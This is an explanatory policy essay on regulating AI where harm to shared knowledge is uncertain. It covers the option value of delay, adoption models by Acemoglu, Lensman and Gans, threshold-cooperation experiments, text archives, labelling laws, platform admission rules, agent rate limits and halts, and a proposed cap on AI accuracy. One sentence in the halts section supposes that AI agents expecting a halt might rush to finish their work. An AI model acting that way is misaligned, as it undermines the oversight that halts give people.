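Waiting can be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely. If the harm is irreversible and a year's wait would reveal it, waiting gives up 10 and avoids an expected loss of 200 times the probability of harm, so it is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 5 per cent. Someone who compared only deploying now with never deploying would deploy at any probability below 24 per cent.

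Waiting can also be worthwhile if the year's research is imperfect. If the research has a probability q of detecting a harmful system, and society deploys whenever the research finds no harm, waiting is worth 40q. This is more than deploying now is worth if q is above 25 per cent.

### Learning in the laboratory or through use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to argue for adopting AI slowly. In its model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster, after which some industries that adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more industries should adopt the technology over time.

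In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. Half the industries using it by then would be unable to stop, and the damage would be one to five times their output. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster and 8 per cent after twenty. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

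Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is larger than its output. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a short delay now hardly affects it. When the damage is small, faster growth favours faster adoption.

Delay also loses little benefit in their example because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Under their formula, no industry adopts it for about the first 18 years in the slower-growing case, when it would bring little benefit anyway. The same delay would lose much more if it applied to AI systems that already save people hours of work each week.

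Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes a different assumption, made by Acemoglu and Lensman, that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks it suits products such as medicines, which companies can test before they sell them. The assumption fits less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

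If only use reveals the harm, waiting teaches nothing, but society can still start with a partial deployment. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting harm in the first period equals the scale of adoption. Applied to the worked case, deploying at a share x of full scale is worth

50x − 40x²

The calculation assumes that a share x of the harm is permanent if the trial exposes it, and that society deploys fully if the trial finds nothing. The best share is 62.5 per cent, which is worth 15.6, compared with 10 for full deployment. A trial at 10 per cent is worth only 4.6, because it usually finds nothing and full deployment then follows. If a trial that small were certain to expose the harm, it would be worth 37.

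Learning through use can even justify trying a technology that would lose on average if fully deployed. If the chance of harm is 25 per cent, full deployment loses 2.5 on average, but a trial at 60 per cent of full scale gains 5.5. Gans finds the same pattern when adoption is irreversible. Regulators who expect a technology to be safe should slow adoption to learn more, while mildly pessimistic ones may have reason to allow some use. When adoption is reversible, learning through use is a reason to adopt faster, because people can withdraw the technology if it proves harmful.

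Gans's approach is difficult to apply to a commons with a threshold because it assumes that damage grows in proportion to use. We can learn little from one farm's runoff about what a hundred farms would do to a lake. A small trial could find no harm only because it was too small to reach the threshold, and the good result would encourage people to go ahead.

The better assumption depends on the commons. Researchers have studied model collapse by training chains of models in the laboratory, without adding anything to the web. They can test how errors spread among AI agents in isolated copies of a shared memory. But they can't find out in a laboratory whether, over twenty years, a profession will stop sharing what it learns, so most of the evidence on that has to come from AI systems already in use.

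That makes reversibility especially valuable for shared knowledge. In the worked case, being able to stop the harm for 20 raises the value of deploying now from 10 to 46. If waiting would have revealed the harm, the value of the best plan rises only from 40 to 46, but if waiting would have revealed nothing, it rises by the full 36. In *The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary that appeared in the Oman Observer, Gans calls for more small experiments and for ways to make adoption easier to reverse. In his paper, he adds that governments could fund alternative AI designs, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful.

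### Delay can be irreversible too

Rules can also be hard to undo. The officials who administer a temporary restriction, the consultants who help firms comply with it and the established companies it protects from new competitors may all want to keep it. Some benefits lost through delay can't be recovered either. If a useful medical system arrives five years late, it can't help the people who died in the meantime.

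Even the prospect of a rule may discourage invention. Gans cites research in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent when manufacturers faced a possible extension of their legal liability. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful inventions, and some of the lost implants might have been dangerous, but the fall is large enough to take seriously.

To include this risk in the worked case, suppose there is a probability r that a one-year delay becomes a permanent ban, even if the research finds no harm. Waiting is then worth 40q(1 − r). If the research is certain to expose a harmful system, waiting is better than deploying now if r is below 75 per cent. If the research has only a 50 per cent chance of exposing it, a 50 per cent chance of a permanent ban is enough to cancel the advantage. Regulators who want to preserve option value should therefore give a restriction an expiry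 date and pay for research while it lasts.

A restriction also gives up less of the technology's benefit if it covers only the riskiest uses. Acemoglu and Lensman propose that industries with low potential damage should be free to choose when to adopt the technology, while the rest wait until a set date. A tax on all uses would delay adoption but could not change which industries adopt first. The order matters because the industries that do the most damage to others may lose little themselves. AI-written disinformation, for example, could harm a democracy while earning money for the platforms that carry it.

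### Why an uncertain threshold is a poor deterrent

The argument so far treats society as one decision-maker, but a commons has many users. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether groups can avoid crossing a threshold when its location is uncertain. They put 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15.

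The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, but the range of possible values differed. Before contributing, the students told one another how much they intended to give, but these pledges were not binding.

| Threshold (chips) | Outcome in ten groups | Students who gave as much as they had pledged |
|---|---|---:|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
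| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 made cooperation fail, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted from the incentives. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. With a range of 10, it also cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so a student whose group is already within the range should buy it. With a range of 20, it cuts the chance by only 5 percentage points, worth €0.75, so the student does better to keep the money. Buying is worthwhile only if the range is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

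The group would still gain from that chip. With a range of 20, it returns €0.50 to the ten members together and reduces their expected losses by €7.50. The groups failed because each student, like each community sharing a lake, bore the cost of a contribution that mostly helped others. Students also broke their promises more often as the range widened, which fits the idea that trust depends on incentives.

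The participants were students playing for small sums, and they knew the exact probabilities, whereas nobody knows the odds for an AI commons. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier threshold experiments treated uncertainty as a known risk. It also reports that the less certain people are about the size of a shared resource, the more they tend to overestimate it and take too much.

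Better measurement of the threshold could help, but it would have to be very precise. Hurlstone's team estimated from its earlier experiment on warnings that people need to know the threshold to within about 10 per cent before a warning affects cooperation, according to Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change*. No estimate for an AI commons comes close to that precision. It would be unwise to expect developers to hold back voluntarily because a threshold might exist. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement instead, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that protects the ozone layer.

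### Archives of human text

An archive of text from before 2022 lets developers interrupt the loop in which models learn from the output of earlier models, because they can always start again from the archive. It also preserves a record for historians and anyone else who needs to know what people wrote before AI could imitate them.

Gans suggests adding timestamps that nobody can alter. A library would compute a short fingerprint of each document and record it in a public ledger held by many organisations. Changing even one letter would change the fingerprint, so anyone could check whether the text matched the original. Readers could then distrust a supposedly old document that had no timestamp.

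A timestamp proves that a document existed on a certain date, but not that it is true or that a person wrote it. An archive also cannot supply new human knowledge. Gans suggests that governments might support the creation of new writing or other data for future models, because AI trained on people's writing can reduce their incentive to write. This would be expensive, and someone would have to decide what to pay for.

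### Labels and proof of origin

Labels interrupt the same loop later, by letting developers identify AI text and leave it out of training data or give it less weight. Labels can also help readers judge how much independent evidence they have.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. People and organisations that publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market longer to add the marks.

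China's rules took effect in September 2025 and give platforms a larger role. AI services must visibly label much of their output and record its origin in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for these marks and warn users about suspected AI material. A service can omit the visible label if the user asks it to and accepts responsibility for labelling the output, but the service must keep a record for at least six months.

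Early evidence on compliance mostly concerns images and is discouraging. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025, before the EU's duties applied, and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. Text is harder to label because copying a paragraph into a new document drops the file's metadata. Dolezal and colleagues warn that laws relying on watermarks (hidden patterns in the output) may not be enough because people can easily get around them. They consider AI-text detectors reliable for now but say very short passages can be impossible to classify.

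Partial compliance with labelling would still help developers collect cleaner data from the web. If 35 per cent of new pages contain AI text and 60 per cent of those are correctly labelled, a developer who removes the labelled pages is left with a collection in which about 18 per cent of pages contain AI text. That is about half the original share, but still too high to assume that unlabelled pages are human-written.

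Dolezal and colleagues prefer to verify human origin. An author or publisher could attach a digital signature to a page, much as the C2PA standard attaches a signed history to photographs and other files. This would help developers collect text from people willing to vouch for it, but the signer may have copied the text from a chatbot. Rewarding signatures could also disadvantage people with good reasons to write anonymously. Dolezal and colleagues also want search engines to favour pages that add variety, which would counter the loss of independent sources more directly.

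### Admission rules on shared platforms

Admission rules limit how much poor AI text enters an encyclopaedia or archive, and therefore how much of it later readers and models learn from. They also protect the volunteers who check submissions. Wikipedia and arXiv have introduced such rules.

In Nettasinghe and Zhao's simulation, when the archive was already healthy, tightening the admission rule alone improved the archive's quality and the skill of models trained on it. It also left the archive smaller, because the stricter rule excluded most AI contributions.

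How strict the rule should be depends on the subject. Nettasinghe and Zhao's settings for medical research would admit about 27 per cent of contributions from a model that is 85 per cent accurate, while those for open-source software would admit about 88 per cent. The medical archive ends up with higher quality but grows less than the software archive. A programmer can often test a doubtful piece of code before using it, so the looser rule makes more sense for software than for drug doses.

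These rules can fail if volunteers have to read everything to enforce them. Limiting submissions per person or requiring checkable sources shifts some of the work back to contributors. Platforms should also save and later review a sample of what they reject, because otherwise they cannot know how much good work they are turning away.

### Limits and automatic halts for AI agents

Errors by AI agents spread through a commons when agents can write to it and other agents rely on what they wrote. The most direct way to prevent this is to let agents propose changes to public records or code but not publish them. Where that would be too slow, the system's owner can log every change and keep a way to reverse each one separately.

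Limiting the rate of changes caps the damage even when nobody knows what might go wrong. An agent that can change only 20 records an hour can spoil at most 120 if someone notices within six hours, or 3,360 if it takes a week. The maximum damage is the rate limit multiplied by the time to detection, so halving both cuts it to a quarter. But a limit for each agent gives little protection if someone can start a thousand agents, so the system also needs a limit on their combined rate.

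An automatic halt stops agents from publishing or passing on claims when a measure of trouble crosses a set level, for example when the number of changes that people have to reverse rises suddenly. American stock exchanges offer a model. Before 3.25 in the afternoon, they pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 per cent, and again if it falls by 13 per cent. If it falls by 20 per cent at any time, they close for the day. In March 2020 the 7 per cent rule stopped trading on four days, and trading resumed each time.

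Halts can also backfire. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with a pause at a 5 per cent fall and a closure at 7 per cent. The market closed twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule. Many observers thought it had made traders rush to sell before the halt. AI agents that expected a halt might similarly hurry to finish their work, so designers should test how agents behave when a halt is near.

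A brief halt is worthwhile even if most alarms are false. If a halt does one unit of harm and prevents 200 when the danger is real, it prevents more harm than it does, on average, as long as more than one alarm in 200 is genuine. But a halt of a few hours does not affect damage that builds up over years, such as the loss of experts.

### A moratorium and then a cap on accuracy

The most drastic proposal comes from Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse, in which accurate AI advice discourages people from learning. They derive a two-phase policy. Regulators first suppress AI advice completely, so that people learn for themselves and rebuild the stock of general knowledge. Once the stock is safely above the threshold, regulators allow AI advice again but permanently limit its accuracy.

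In the model, regulators do this by adding random errors to the advice. If the AI's own precision is τA and the added noise has precision κ, the precision that reaches users is

τ = 1/(1/τA + 1/κ)

The best cap on AI precision balances better advice today against less general knowledge later. In the illustrative case with α = 1.2, where knowledge collapses once AI precision passes about 0.56, the best cap is about 0.15. To bring an AI with a precision of 1 down to that level, regulators would have to add noise with almost six times the variance of the AI's own errors. People would then be only about 1 per cent better off than with no AI advice, counting the quality of their decisions and the effort they put in.

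The moratorium has a weaker justification than the cap. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so a moratorium of any finite length does not lower that average. They note that a moratorium is unnecessary if the stock of knowledge is already high enough. In the illustrative case, a cap of 0.15 works without a moratorium as long as the stock is above 0.01, a level it could not reach for about 100 periods.

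Kallel and El Louadi consider the cap politically infeasible. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that imposed the cap alone would put itself at a disadvantage. Accuracy also has many dimensions, so regulators would struggle to define a limit and to check whether foreign developers complied. They think limits within particular professions and warnings like those on medicines are more realistic. Even a professional limit would be hard to defend to a patient who received worse advice so that doctors would keep learning.

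The case for the cap also depends on the model's unmeasured effort response, and it weakens if AI adds general knowledge of its own.

Helping people share what they learn is a more attractive remedy. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, it always improves welfare and makes collapse less likely, and Kallel and El Louadi prefer it too. The MIT Stone Center's examples are public forums, professional networks and open repositories. An employer could let staff publish the solutions they find with AI, or an AI service could offer to turn a solved problem into a public answer after removing private details. Someone would still have to check those answers, or the service would add to the reviewers' workload.

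The design of AI services could help as well. The companion model by Acemoglu and colleagues suggests that an AI system that summarises people's beliefs should not update too quickly. In the model, the training data can be weighted so that the system reliably improves what people learn across many settings, but only if the system updates slowly.

### What to do if there is no threshold

Several of these measures would be worth taking even if damage only rose and fell with pressure. Logs, reversible changes and rate limits for agents reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes. Better sharing of knowledge helps people whether or not a collapse is possible. Short automatic halts are worth having wherever errors can spread faster than people can respond, even if the errors would eventually die out on their own.

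Admission rules make sense where reviewers already have more work than they can do, since a growing backlog is harmful even if it doesn't start a feedback loop. Platforms should loosen the rules if submissions fall or checking becomes easier. Machine-readable labels are worth requiring because AI companies can add them easily, but neither developers nor readers should rely on them alone.

A moratorium on AI advice fails this test, because its purpose in the model is to lift knowledge above a threshold. The cap on accuracy could in theory improve welfare without a threshold, since Acemoglu and colleagues find a best level of accuracy even when knowledge declines smoothly. But if the decline is smooth and reversible, governments can wait for evidence that people are learning less before they make useful advice less accurate. A general slowdown of AI is also harder to justify when people can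 reverse the damage, although delaying a particular use may still be sensible if research is likely to show soon whether it is safe.

Archiving is the most urgent of these measures because nobody can copy a web page after its last copy has disappeared. A government can still pass a labelling law or limit agents' permissions next year, when it may have better evidence.
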